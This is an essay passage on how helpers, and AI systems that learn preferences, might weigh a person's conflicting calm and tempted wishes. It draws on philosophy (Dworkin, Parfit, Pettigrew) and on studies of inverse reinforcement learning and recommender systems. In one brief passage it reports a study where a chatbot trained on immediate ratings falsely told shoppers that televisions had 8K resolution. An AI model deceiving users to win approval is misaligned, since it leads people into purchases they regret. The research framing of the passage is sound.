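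None of these experiments compared a calm state with a hot one, and observers who share a bias can still be right about a particular case. But the results should caution anyone who designs a system to serve people's "real" wishes. A designer who disapproves of smoking will naturally see a smoker's calm resolution to quit as her true self. To check whether calmness is the reason, the designer could imagine a man who calmly plans to hide money from his wife and wants to confess only when he sees her cry. If the designer thinks the wish to confess reflects the man's true self, calmness was not the reason for the judgment about the smoker. An AI system trained on human judgments about authenticity might also learn to treat the wishes people approve of as the authentic ones, though these experiments did not test that.

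### When the calm verdict should prevail

Preferring a person's calm verdict is justified when she will be calm when she experiences most of the consequences, knows from experience what the hot state is like, and returns to the same verdict each time she recovers. The case is stronger if the temptation recurs, because then she can gain from a general rule even by the standards she holds while tempted, and if she is likely to be glad of the rule years later. A woman who has smoked for twenty years and regrets every relapse probably meets all these conditions.

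A person's calm judgment doesn't deserve more weight merely because she is calm, or because someone else approves of what she wants when she is. It deserves little extra weight if she has never been in the hot state, or if the feeling has drawn her attention to a fact she usually avoids. When most of the harm occurs during the hot state itself, her calm judgment may reflect only her distance from that state.

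A woman expecting her first child may plan to refuse pain relief, but she does not yet know what labour will feel like. If she asks for relief once it begins, she knows more about the pain than when she made the plan, and she is the one who has to bear it. Her midwife has no good reason to hold her to the plan. If this were her third labour, and she had written beforehand that she accepted relief in the first two and still regretted it years later, the midwife would have a reason to remind her of what she wrote and ask again whether she wants relief.

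## What other rules could settle a conflict between endorsements?

Philosophers and economists have proposed several other rules for helping a person when her endorsements conflict and calmness doesn't settle which should prevail. A helper could act only where she endorses the same thing in every state, follow the view she has held longest, or hold her to an earlier commitment. The helper could also defer to her current view, to the view she will have when she looks back on the decision, or to some weighted combination of all of these.

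Three cases show how the rules differ. In the first, the smoker has given her cigarettes to her partner and told him not to hand them over. At four on Monday she craves one, judges that smoking it is right, and asks for it. On Tuesday she will disapprove again. In the second, a woman planned during her first pregnancy to refuse pain relief, asks for it in labour, and will later return to her original view and wish she had gone without it.

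The third is Margo, a middle-aged woman with advancing dementia whom the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed in *Life's Dominion* (1993). She is sociable, clearly enjoys her life and has not said she wants to die. Dworkin supposes that years earlier she signed an advance directive, an instruction about her future medical care, refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure, and she cheerfully takes pills when a nurse offers them.

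### Acting only where all states agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, wanted a standard of welfare that never overrules a person's choices. They describe each choice by a set of options, *X*, and an "ancillary condition", *d*. This is a feature of the situation, such as the date or the wording, that may affect what she chooses but is not part of what she gets. Let *C*(*X*, *d*) be the options she would be willing to choose. Then *x* is unambiguously better than *y*, which they write *xP\*y*, if

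*y* ∉ *C*(*X*, *d*) for every relevant (*X*, *d*) in which both *x* and *y* are available.

In other words, she never chooses *y* when she could have *x*. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this relation cannot be circular, with *a* better than *b*, *b* better than *c* and *c* better than *a*. They also prove that it settles more comparisons than any other relation that never overrules choice.

The definition concerns choices, but we can apply it to endorsements by asking what a person approves of. Bernheim and Rangel would treat hunger as part of the outcome, not as an ancillary condition. Similarly, the smoker's craving at four is part of what she is judging, and only when she judges it should vary.

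Suppose her partner could give her a nicotine patch, one cigarette, a whole packet or nothing, and she ranks these as follows:

| When she judges | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning, calm | Patch | Nothing | One cigarette | Whole packet |
| Monday afternoon, craving | One cigarette | Patch | Whole packet | Nothing |

The two rankings agree on three of the six possible pairs. In both, she prefers the patch to nothing, the patch to the packet, and one cigarette to the packet. The rule therefore helps her partner see that a patch is better than an outright refusal, but it does not help him choose between the patch and one cigarette, which is the choice they are likely to argue about.

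The rule leaves much more undecided when benefits are distant. Bernheim and Rangel apply it to the model of present bias, in which β reduces the value of everything that is not immediate. In this model, *x* is unambiguously better than *y* only if it is still worth more when we multiply its delayed value by β for every period of delay, but multiply the delayed value of *y* by β only once. Suppose each period is a day, β is 0.95 and there is no ordinary impatience. A health benefit 90 days away then counts for 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1 per cent of its value, so giving up a pleasure today for it is unambiguously better only if the benefit is about 100 times as large. The requirement is so strict because the rule covers every way of arranging the decision, including some in which a person takes the pleasure today because she foresees that she would give up the later benefit before it arrived.

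Bernheim and Rangel would narrow the disagreement by excluding choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. They argue that addictive drugs disrupt the brain's forecasts of value when drug-related cues are present, so they would disregard choices made near those cues. That would settle the smoker's case in favour of her morning view. But the result would then depend on a disputed claim about the brain rather than on agreement between her views in different states.

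They also accept that almost all the choices of someone with dementia may be suspect. They suggest using the choices of similar people who can still decide, including people who respond to experiences in the same way. Most people who enjoyed life as much as Margo would presumably take the antibiotics.

### Counting how long she holds each view

A helper could avoid judging which state is wiser by counting every hour equally. Suppose the smoker is awake for 16 hours and has four 20-minute cravings, during which she approves of smoking. She then approves for 80 minutes and disapproves for 880, so disapproval outweighs approval by 11 to 1.

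Bernheim and Rangel consider a similar rule, which is to follow what a person ordinarily chooses and ignore the exceptions. They point out that there are many ways to count what is ordinary. The smoker may hardly think about cigarettes when she is calm. If she thinks about whether to smoke five times a day, four of them during cravings, then counting each occasion gives a majority of 4 to 1 in favour of smoking.

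Counting hours also gives a craving more weight as it gets worse. If she craved a cigarette for nine of her 16 waking hours in the first days after quitting, the rule would favour smoking, even though her reasons for quitting would be just as good as before.

The woman in labour is a more serious counterexample. If she made her plan ten weeks before the birth, she held it for 1,680 hours. If she then wants relief for ten hours, the plan outweighs that wish by 168 to 1 under this rule, even though all the pain falls within those ten hours. Bernheim and Rangel make a related objection, that people may judge best in a rare condition, since they may understand their needs most accurately when those needs are immediate.

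For Margo, the answer would depend on how long she had had dementia. If she formed her view at 50 and developed dementia at 55, her doctors should withhold antibiotics when she is 59 and give them when she is 61, even if nothing else about her has changed.

### Letting an earlier commitment bind

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argues that we should respect people's decisions, even those we think unwise, because autonomy lets people give their lives a character of their own, so that we "lead our own lives rather than being led along them". He finds it inadequate to say that each person usually knows her own interests best, because we let people smoke even when they think it is bad for them.

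Someone with serious dementia can no longer shape her life in this way, so on Dworkin's view her present choices lack this kind of authority. But she once could, and how her life ends is part of its character. Her earlier instructions therefore keep their authority, and Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy.

Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids blood transfusions. The man signs a document refusing them even if he later begs for one. If he begs while he is of sound mind, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the transfusion, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. If he begs while an accident has left him temporarily deranged, and the transfusion would appal him once he recovered, Dworkin thinks they should refuse. The man wants the transfusion and would later regret it in both cases, but only in the first does he still have the capacity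 to revise his convictions.

On this view, an earlier commitment binds a person only once she has lost that capacity. The smoker and the woman in labour still have it, and Dworkin counts at least some cases of giving in to temptation as exercises of autonomy, so their new requests replace their old instructions. Margo's directive still applies because she has lost the capacity.

Dworkin admits that his argument has "austere consequences", because it would also apply to a patient who pleaded for her life. He allows that doctors might have other good reasons to treat her, but says they would still be violating her autonomy. In *Life's Dominion* he also argued that following the directive is in Margo's best interests, however contented she is. Many people will find this hard to accept, because she would lose a life she enjoys for a plan she no longer remembers.

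*Later Selves and Moral Principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a commitment that might bind someone who is fully competent. A young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his socialist ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent. Years later his ideals have faded, and he asks her for that consent.

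Parfit thinks that if the smoker's partner has promised not to give her cigarettes, her begging does not release him, because addiction clouds her judgement. He says the same about extreme pain, so if the midwife had promised to enforce the plan of the woman in labour, the woman could not release her from that promise while in extreme pain. But nothing clouds the nobleman's judgement, and people of sound mind can normally release others from promises.

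Parfit suggests that the wife may still feel bound because she made her promise to the young man she married. She may regard her middle-aged husband as only that man's later self, who cannot release her from it. Parfit argues that this way of thinking is more plausible if being the same person over time consists only of bodily and psychological connections, which can weaken.

Dworkin and Parfit therefore rely on opposite assumptions. Dworkin needs Margo to be the same person as the woman who signed the directive, and he says he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if she were not. In Parfit's example, the wife is bound because her husband is, in a sense, no longer the same person. But if someone has become a different self, it is hard to see why the earlier self should control what happens to the later one. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues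 that doctors should not follow the directive of a patient with dementia who is, at best, only weakly connected to the person who wrote it. Margo's directive also concerns her life, which is a more serious matter than the land the nobleman's earlier self gave away.

### Letting the person who is there now decide

The law professor Rebecca Dresser sides with the present Margo. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, supports this view by arguing that people often overestimate how much illness and injury will harm their well-being, and that many who become disabled enjoy life more than healthy people expect. She adds that patients with dementia have often forgotten the values behind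 their directives and now care about other things.

The first reason is decisive only if Margo refused treatment because she expected to be miserable. Dworkin could reply that Margo may have foreseen her contentment and still not wanted her life to end that way. Dresser would then have to rely on the second reason, that it would be wrong to sacrifice a woman who is enjoying her life to values she no longer has.

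Dworkin distinguishes people's interest in pleasant experiences from their "critical interests", which come from their convictions about what makes a life good. He thinks that dementia patients like Margo can no longer form critical interests, but in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska argues that some can. If Margo still thinks it important to be kind to the other residents, for instance, that conviction gives her a critical interest, and her present values compete with her old ones.

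Dresser wants doctors and families to examine how each choice would affect the patient and to reject those that would be painful or distressing, even if the patient asks for them. A simpler rule would be to always follow the person's present wishes. That would be easy to apply, but doctors would then give the deranged Jehovah's Witness a transfusion that will horrify him next week. Someone in a manic episode could also cancel a self-binding directive that she wrote for exactly that situation. And anyone who could choose when to ask would have some control over the answer. A tobacco seller, for example, could wait until four o'clock to offer the smoker a cigarette.

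### Asking how she will see it afterwards

A person looking back on a decision seems to be a good judge of it, because she has lived through the craving or the pain and knows what came of it. However, people often come to approve of whatever happened to them, so her approval may not show that the decision was good.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of Deborah, who has a virus and is deciding when to become pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about age forty. If she waits three months, the virus and this risk will be gone. Deborah would come to love either child and would not wish she had had the other one instead. So if she conceives now, she will be glad she did, but this is a terrible reason not to wait.

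Let *U*ₐ(*b*) be the value that a person would place on outcome *b* after choosing *a*. She is glad that she chose *a* if *U*ₐ(*a*) > *U*ₐ(*b*). Pettigrew argues that we should instead compare *U*ₐ(*a*) with *U*_b(*b*), and also consider what she values now, because both values in the first comparison come from someone whom choice *a* has already changed.

In one of his examples, a reader chooses between a bleak novel and a cheerful one. If she reads the bleak novel, she will value having read it at 3 and would value having read the cheerful one at 1. If she reads the cheerful novel, she will value having read it at 9 and would value having read the bleak one at 5. She will be glad of her choice either way, but she will value what she read at 9 if she chooses the cheerful novel and at only 3 if she chooses the bleak one.

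Some people would regret either choice. In an example from Pettigrew, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that her own book would disappoint her, but if she doesn't write it, she will always think it would have been good. A rule that allowed only choices she would later approve of would forbid both options.

Retrospective approval is better evidence when it does not depend on which option the person took. The smoker is sorry on Tuesday if she smoked and glad if she didn't, so both versions of her favour refusing the cigarette. The woman in labour is harder to judge, because she may return to her original plan only after forgetting how bad the pain was. The test is one-sided for Margo. If she takes the antibiotics, she will probably go on enjoying her life, but if she dies, she cannot approve or disapprove of the choice.

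### Weighing all her selves together

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as something like a company, whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive and decides on behalf of all of them. To value an option, she takes a weighted average of the values that her selves place on it:

*U*(*a*) = α₁*U*₁(*a*) + α₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + αₙ*U*ₙ(*a*).

Here *U*ᵢ(*a*) is how much her *i*th self values the outcome of choosing *a*, and the weights α add up to 1. When the outcome is uncertain, she averages over the possibilities using her present beliefs about how likely each one is.

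Pettigrew illustrates this with Aneri, who is choosing between police work and conservation. She values conservation work at 6 and always will. She and her past self value police work at 2, but if she joined the police she would come to value it at 18. If her future self's weight is α, police work is worth 2(1 − α) + 18α, which exceeds 6 when α is more than one-quarter. If her past, present and future selves have equal weights, α is one-third, so she should join the police.

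Several of the other rules are special cases of this one. Giving all the weight to the present self lets that self decide, and giving it all to a past self makes an earlier commitment binding. Weighting the selves in proportion to time is like counting hours, except that the formula also includes how strongly each self cares.

In the earlier model of present bias, the smoker valued Monday's cigarette at −0.93 on Sunday and 2.02 on Monday. Suppose she also values it at −0.93 on Tuesday. With equal weights, the average is

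(−0.93 + 2.02 − 0.93)/3 = 0.05,

so she should smoke, though only just. If we give her craving self one-twelfth of the weight, to match the 80 minutes that she spends craving, the average is −0.68 and she should not.

Pettigrew would probably deny that most smokers face this conflict. He thinks people who give in to temptation usually keep their underlying values and fail to act on them. But the formula applies to a smoker whose judgement has shifted, and its result then depends on the weights.

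He suggests giving more weight to selves who share the present self's memories, beliefs and values, and to past selves whose sacrifices still benefit the present self. For Margo these considerations conflict. She has little in common with the woman who signed the directive, but that woman may have saved for years to pay for the care Margo now enjoys.

*Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) argues that the theory gives limited practical guidance because rationality puts almost no constraints on the weights. Pettigrew's Fernando can commit himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that when he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should, because the retired Fernando's values are so far from his present ones. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will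 prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least as reasonable to give more weight to the morally better values. But then someone has to decide which values are better, and a helper who does so may favour the self she agrees with.

The formula can also give different answers when we describe the same decision differently. In one of Pettigrew's examples, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If he describes the outcome only as becoming her parent, adoption scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he distinguishes between Sophie turning out to be an introvert and an extrovert, adoption scores 0. The scores differ because his values would change along with his beliefs about her, and those beliefs might be wrong. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe every option in enough detail to cover everything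 any of his selves will ever care about, which would be hard to do for oneself and harder to do on someone else's behalf.

### What the rules recommend

The table gives each rule's answer in the three cases. It lists Dworkin's version of the commitment rule separately from a simpler one that holds people to their commitments even if they are still competent to change them.

| Rule | Smoker asks for a cigarette | Woman in labour asks for relief | Margo needs antibiotics |
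|---|---|---|---|
| Act only where all states agree | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Follow the view held longest | Refuse, unless she craves for most of the day | Refuse | Withhold, until she has had dementia for longer than she held her earlier view |
| Earlier commitment always binds | Refuse | Refuse | Withhold |
| Earlier commitment binds once capacity is lost (Dworkin) | Give | Give | Withhold |
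| Follow present wishes | Give | Give | Treat |
| Follow the retrospective view | Refuse | Probably refuse | Treat |
| Weigh all selves (Pettigrew) | Depends on the weights | Give, unless her self in labour has very little weight | Depends on the weights |

There are good reasons to refuse the cigarette if the smoker has regretted every relapse for twenty years, and to give pain relief to a woman in her first labour. Pettigrew's rule is the only one in the table that can lead to both choices, and only because we are free to choose weights that produce them.

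The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes another standard for people who decide on behalf of patients: doing whatever would generally be good for the patient. A helper who followed this standard could also refuse the cigarette and give the pain relief. But she would be relying on her own view of what is good for the person, and the person's endorsements would matter only as evidence.

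### What a helper could find out

Present wishes are the easiest to discover because a helper can ask about them. Following an earlier commitment requires a record of it, and Dworkin requires an actual decision that anticipated the present circumstances. He does not think a helper respects a patient's autonomy by guessing from her character and habits what she would have wanted. Most people with dementia have made no such decision, so his rule cannot settle their cases.

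To find out where a person's states agree, a helper has to ask her the same question in each one. The smoker's partner could ask her to rank the patch and the other options one morning and again during a craving. Counting hours would require something like the smartphone diaries that researchers use with smokers. However, repeated questions can strengthen a smoker's intention to quit.

Nobody can consult a future self, but a person's past reactions are a reasonable substitute if she has been through the same thing before. The smoker's partner may remember how the smoker felt after her last five lapses, but a first-time mother has no earlier births for a midwife to draw on. Pettigrew's formula requires the most information, because the helper must measure how strongly each self cares on a common scale and decide how much weight to give each self.

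### Stakes and reversibility

A helper who is unsure which view should prevail can still compare the costs of being wrong. Let *q* be the probability that the earlier view should prevail. Let *A* be the harm of wrongly overriding that view, and *B* the harm of wrongly enforcing it. Enforcing it does less expected harm if *qA* > (1 − *q*)*B*, or

*q* > *B*/(*A* + *B*).

Suppose the smoker's partner thinks that wrongly giving her the cigarette, and perhaps restarting her habit, would be three times as bad as wrongly making her sit through a craving. He should then refuse if there is more than a one-in-four chance that her earlier view should prevail. He can also reconsider in an hour, when the craving will probably have faded.

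The midwife cannot postpone her decision in the same way, because the woman suffers during any delay. If wrongly refusing relief would be four times as bad as wrongly giving it, the midwife should refuse only if she is more than 80 per cent sure that the plan should prevail.

Margo's doctor can't correct a mistake if she withholds the antibiotics, but if she gives them, she can still follow the directive the next time Margo falls ill. This is a strong reason to treat Margo while there is serious doubt. But if Dworkin is right, treatment also does irreversible harm, because it adds time with dementia that Margo wanted to avoid. And a doctor who uses the same argument at every illness will never follow the directive, so at some point she has to decide whether the directive has any authority.

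## What can an AI infer from a person whose endorsements change?

A preference learner can predict someone's choices very well without identifying what she endorses. The same record of choices fits many combinations of values and mistakes, so designers have to make assumptions about which choices express her values. Asking her helps, but her answers depend on the state she is in and what she knows at the time.

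### Working backwards from choices

Many preference learners use inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in ways that earn more reward, which is a numerical score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists independently developed closely related methods. In both fields, researchers record people's choices, assume a formula that connects preferences to choices, and find the preferences that make the recorded choices most likely.

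The usual formula allows for some randomness. If accepting a cigarette is worth *v* more to the smoker than refusing it, she accepts with probability

*P* = e^*v*/(1 + e^*v*), and therefore *v* = ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)).

Suppose she accepts 90 per cent of the cigarettes offered during a craving and 10 per cent of those offered when she is calm. If a system records 80 offers during cravings and 20 when she is calm, she accepts 72 + 2 = 74 of the 100. The formula gives *v* = ln(74/26) = 1.05, which suggests that she likes cigarettes. If the system had recorded 50 offers in each state, she would have accepted 50 of the 100, and *v* would be zero. The estimate depends on when the system recorded her choices, and neither value describes her in either state.

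The method works well when people's mistakes matter less. Rawat and Rust cite a project that applied it to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, safety and scenery. The project improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Three explanations of one record

A more careful system would record whether the smoker was craving each time. Let *v*(*s*) be what accepting a cigarette is worth to her in state *s*, compared with refusing it, and let *b*(*s*) be any push on her choice that does not reflect what she values. Then

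ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *v*(*s*) + *b*(*s*).

Her choices reveal only the sum, which is −2.2 when she is calm and +2.2 when she is craving. At least three models produce those totals:

| Model | Calm | Craving | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving is an error | *v* = −2.2, *b* = 0 | *v* = −2.2, *b* = +4.4 | Never offer a cigarette |
| Calm refusal is an error | *v* = +2.2, *b* = −4.4 | *v* = +2.2, *b* = 0 | Offer one at any time |
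| Her preferences depend on her state | *v* = −2.2, *b* = 0 | *v* = +2.2, *b* = 0 | Offer one only during cravings |

All three models predict that she will accept 10 per cent of the time when calm and 90 per cent when craving. Watching her for another year would make those percentages more precise but would not help anyone choose between the models.

If she gives her cigarettes to her partner in the morning, that suggests she regards her afternoon smoking as a mistake, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations. Her preferences may depend on her state, and projection bias may have misled her that morning, or her calm refusals may be errors and giving the cigarettes away another one.

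An AI can't infer from behaviour alone whether a person approves of what she wants. Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts both take the drug, but only the willing addict approves of his desire for it. Similarly, even if a person's preferences depend on her emotional state, an AI that learns this knows only what she wants in each state.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person as a reward combined with a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. Their first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce exactly the behaviour observed.

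Scientists usually reject contrived explanations like this in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that some of the simplest descriptions are absurd. One is that the smoker values nothing and happens to behave as she does. Another is that she values doing exactly what she does and is perfectly rational. A third is that she hates doing exactly what she does and always chooses the worst option.

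Every plausible description also has an opposite that is about equally simple. Suppose the smoker values her health and pursues it imperfectly. If we reverse both her values and her planner, we get someone who wants to be ill and is bad at achieving it. The second description predicts the same behavior and is longer by only a couple of minus signs.

The result has some limits. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one. They also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of human biases would be much longer than the absurd descriptions. Their argument about opposites does not depend on that claim.

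Experiments can resolve some other ambiguities about what people value. Someone who walks to a shop every afternoon and buys cigarettes might want the cigarettes or the walk, and we could find out by seeing what she does when the shop runs out. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify her rewards, apart from a constant. But the proof applies only when we know the formula by which she chooses. If we don't know what mistakes she makes, we can't rule out that she makes different ones in each environment.

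People nevertheless often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share "normative assumptions" about what people value and what counts as approximately rational. Some of these are uncontroversial, such as the assumption that professional tennis players want to win each game. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers used this assumption to work out what the players believed about where to serve.

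For the smoker, each of the three models follows from a different assumption. If a cigarette is worth the same to her whether she is calm or craving, and her calm choices are free of error, then smoking during a craving is a mistake. If it is worth the same in both states but her choices during cravings are free of error, then refusing when calm is the mistake. If she makes no systematic errors in either state, her preferences depend on her state. A programmer who picks one of these models is deciding how much authority the calm state deserves.

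A system could also ask her. Her answers are themselves behaviour, so it would still need an assumption to interpret them, but it could make progress with the modest assumption that she usually says what she thinks. Her answer at four could then show whether she still endorsed not smoking, but not whether the craving had distorted her judgement, because she would be craving a cigarette when she gave it.

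### Modelling people who give in to temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a preference learner that allows for temptation. They gave the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit, and pointed out that a system could predict this person's behaviour well without identifying what they value.

Their model multiplies the value of anything *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where a larger *k* means more impatience. Like the present-biased smoker, someone who discounts the future this way may abandon a plan as a temptation gets close. In their main example, a person walks through a small town to find lunch. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. A "naive" walker takes that route, expecting to reach the café, but stops for a doughnut. A "sophisticated" walker foresees the temptation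 and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

In one test, the walker chose doughnuts on two occasions and took the longer route to the café on a third. A model without present bias infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and treats the trip to the café as random. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker prefers the café, because the detour could be a way to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café.

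That is modest support, since the margin of error on the 54 per cent was 7 points. Human judges are also a questionable standard. Research on the "true self" suggests they may have favoured the café because they thought vegetarian food was better for the walker. The model also assumes that a person's real preferences are those that remain after the discounting is removed, which is the point in dispute when endorsements conflict.

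The detour had other possible explanations. For example, the walker might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed, then settled for the café. When people saw the detour without any information about the walker's beliefs or past choices, they explained it more often by a false belief than by temptation.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to more realistic behaviour. They modelled people whose goals stay the same but who look further ahead in some situations than in others. They studied 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a car-overtaking game. Their model correctly predicted 65 per cent of actions in the first game and 72 per cent in the second, compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard method that assumes people plan indefinitely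 far ahead.

This is good evidence that allowing for limited foresight improves predictions. But Kim and colleagues' model assumed that the players' goals stayed the same, so the result does not show that they did. A model in which goals varied with the situation might have predicted the same actions. Planning a few seconds ahead in a game is also very different from deciding whether to quit smoking.

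In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who chooses badly at first because she is still learning. They prove that a system can infer her preferences with guaranteed accuracy under some assumptions about how she learns, and that no such guarantee is possible under others. This could help an AI infer what a smoker wants when she tries several ways of quitting before one works. But their model assumes that the person's goals stay the same, so it would not apply to a smoker whose goals change as well.

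### Users of two minds

Mistaking impulses for values can harm people even when a company means well. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a website to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because the guests emptied it, although some of them may have been hoping the host would take it away.

Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. While the thoughtful self is interested, each post or video is worth *v* to her on average, and *W* is what she could gain by doing something else. After each item, she remains interested with probability *q*. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and she goes on to the next one whether or not her thoughtful self wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". If she visits the site, the expected number of items she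 views is

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the expected benefit to her thoughtful self is

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The second term in each formula describes the items she views after losing interest. These items make her visit longer and leave her worse off. Suppose *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
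| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |

Making the content interesting for longer helps her and making it more moreish harms her, but both raise the number of items from five to six. A site that measures only the length of visits cannot distinguish the two changes. If it keeps increasing moreishness to lengthen visits, it will stop at 7.5 items, where she gains nothing from visiting, because any further increase would make her quit.

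Kleinberg and colleagues show that longer visits can benefit users, up to a point, if moreish content is also more worthwhile. Their model also assumes that the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's actual ones. That assumption is normative, and it would be wrong for someone whose thoughtful self is too strict.

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks whether such a user could train the system to serve her better. In the paper's model, her thoughtful self decides whether to open an item, but her impulsive self decides how long to spend on it. Suppose tempting videos hold her for 10 minutes and useful ones for 4. If she opens every useful video she is shown, she must refuse more than 60 per cent of the tempting ones for the useful ones to produce more viewing time.

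Each time she refuses a video, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead, and that otherwise the system steers her towards what keeps her watching. If she can object in a way that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, she doesn't need to look nearly as far ahead. The click works as a signal because she gains nothing from it directly. But the model assumes that her thoughtful self is in charge each time a new video appears, which may be untrue late at night.

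### Which state does each signal sample?

A system that learns only from people's choices gives the most weight to the states of mind in which they choose most often. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. Other signals reflect other states of mind, and each has weaknesses.

| Signal | State it samples | Main weakness |
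|---|---|---|
| Choices | Whatever state she acts in | Mixes values with impulses and mistakes |
| Ratings in the moment | The state the experience produces | She may not know the consequences yet |
| Ratings days later | Often a calmer state, with more information | She may forget how it felt, or come to approve of whatever happened |
| Stated goals | The state in which she writes or edits them | She may underestimate later temptations |
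| Reasons | The state in which she gives them | She may give whatever reasons come to mind most easily |

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video app that asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video. The question appears once they have watched at least seven seconds or half of it, and they can answer with one click while it plays. Their answers measure satisfaction more directly than viewing time does, but someone could be satisfied with each of 40 videos and still wish she had stopped after the fifth.

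Asking people about a whole session can reveal that kind of regret. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) reports that people felt the most regret about sessions spent on recommended content and comment threads, and less about searching and communicating with others.

### Ratings now and ratings later

A person's rating can change because she learns how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with 200 people who used a chatbot to shop for products that had to meet a given requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants decided whether to buy something and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Half of the participants used a chatbot trained to earn high ratings immediately after a conversation, and the other half used one trained to earn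 high ratings after a simulation of what happened next.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Buyers who regretted their purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so immediate ratings barely showed that one of them was leading many more people into purchases they would regret. In one example, that chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution.

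Both ratings came from the same session, so the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 mainly reflects new information rather than a different emotional state. The drop is a good reason to ask people again once they know the consequences, but it is not evidence that endorsement is unstable in the narrow sense.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a browser extension asked eight people over two weeks to rate real chatbot conversations about subjects such as homework, shopping and travel. When a related email suggested that a participant might have acted on the advice, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked whether they would change their ratings. The participants rated 71 conversations twice, 44 hours apart on average.

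Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points on a 5-point scale, with 32 ratings going down and 8 going up. Ratings of relevance changed most often, with 36 going down and 18 going up. The researchers tested five qualities, and only the change in trust was statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). If nothing had really changed, and the five tests were independent, there would be about a 23 per cent chance of at least one result below 0.05.

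The participants' explanations are more informative than the averages. One had relied on a chatbot when telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then found out that the policy had been repealed. Others changed their views after running code or trying out ideas. All of them had learned something, like Liang and colleagues' shoppers. The study did not measure participants' mood or ask them to rate a conversation twice in the same state, so it cannot show how much ratings vary for other reasons.

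### Goals and reasons

People can also tell a system what they want before temptation arises. *Compass* (2026) tested a tool that lets people describe what they want from a social media feed. Participants added 18 of their 80 preferences directly from the feed, but made 73 of 92 later refinements there. So a goal that someone wrote while planning how to spend her time may, after these edits, reflect what she wanted while scrolling. Some of the edits were probably improvements, because people have to use a goal to see what it does to their feed. A system that kept the earlier versions could ask her the next day which she prefers.

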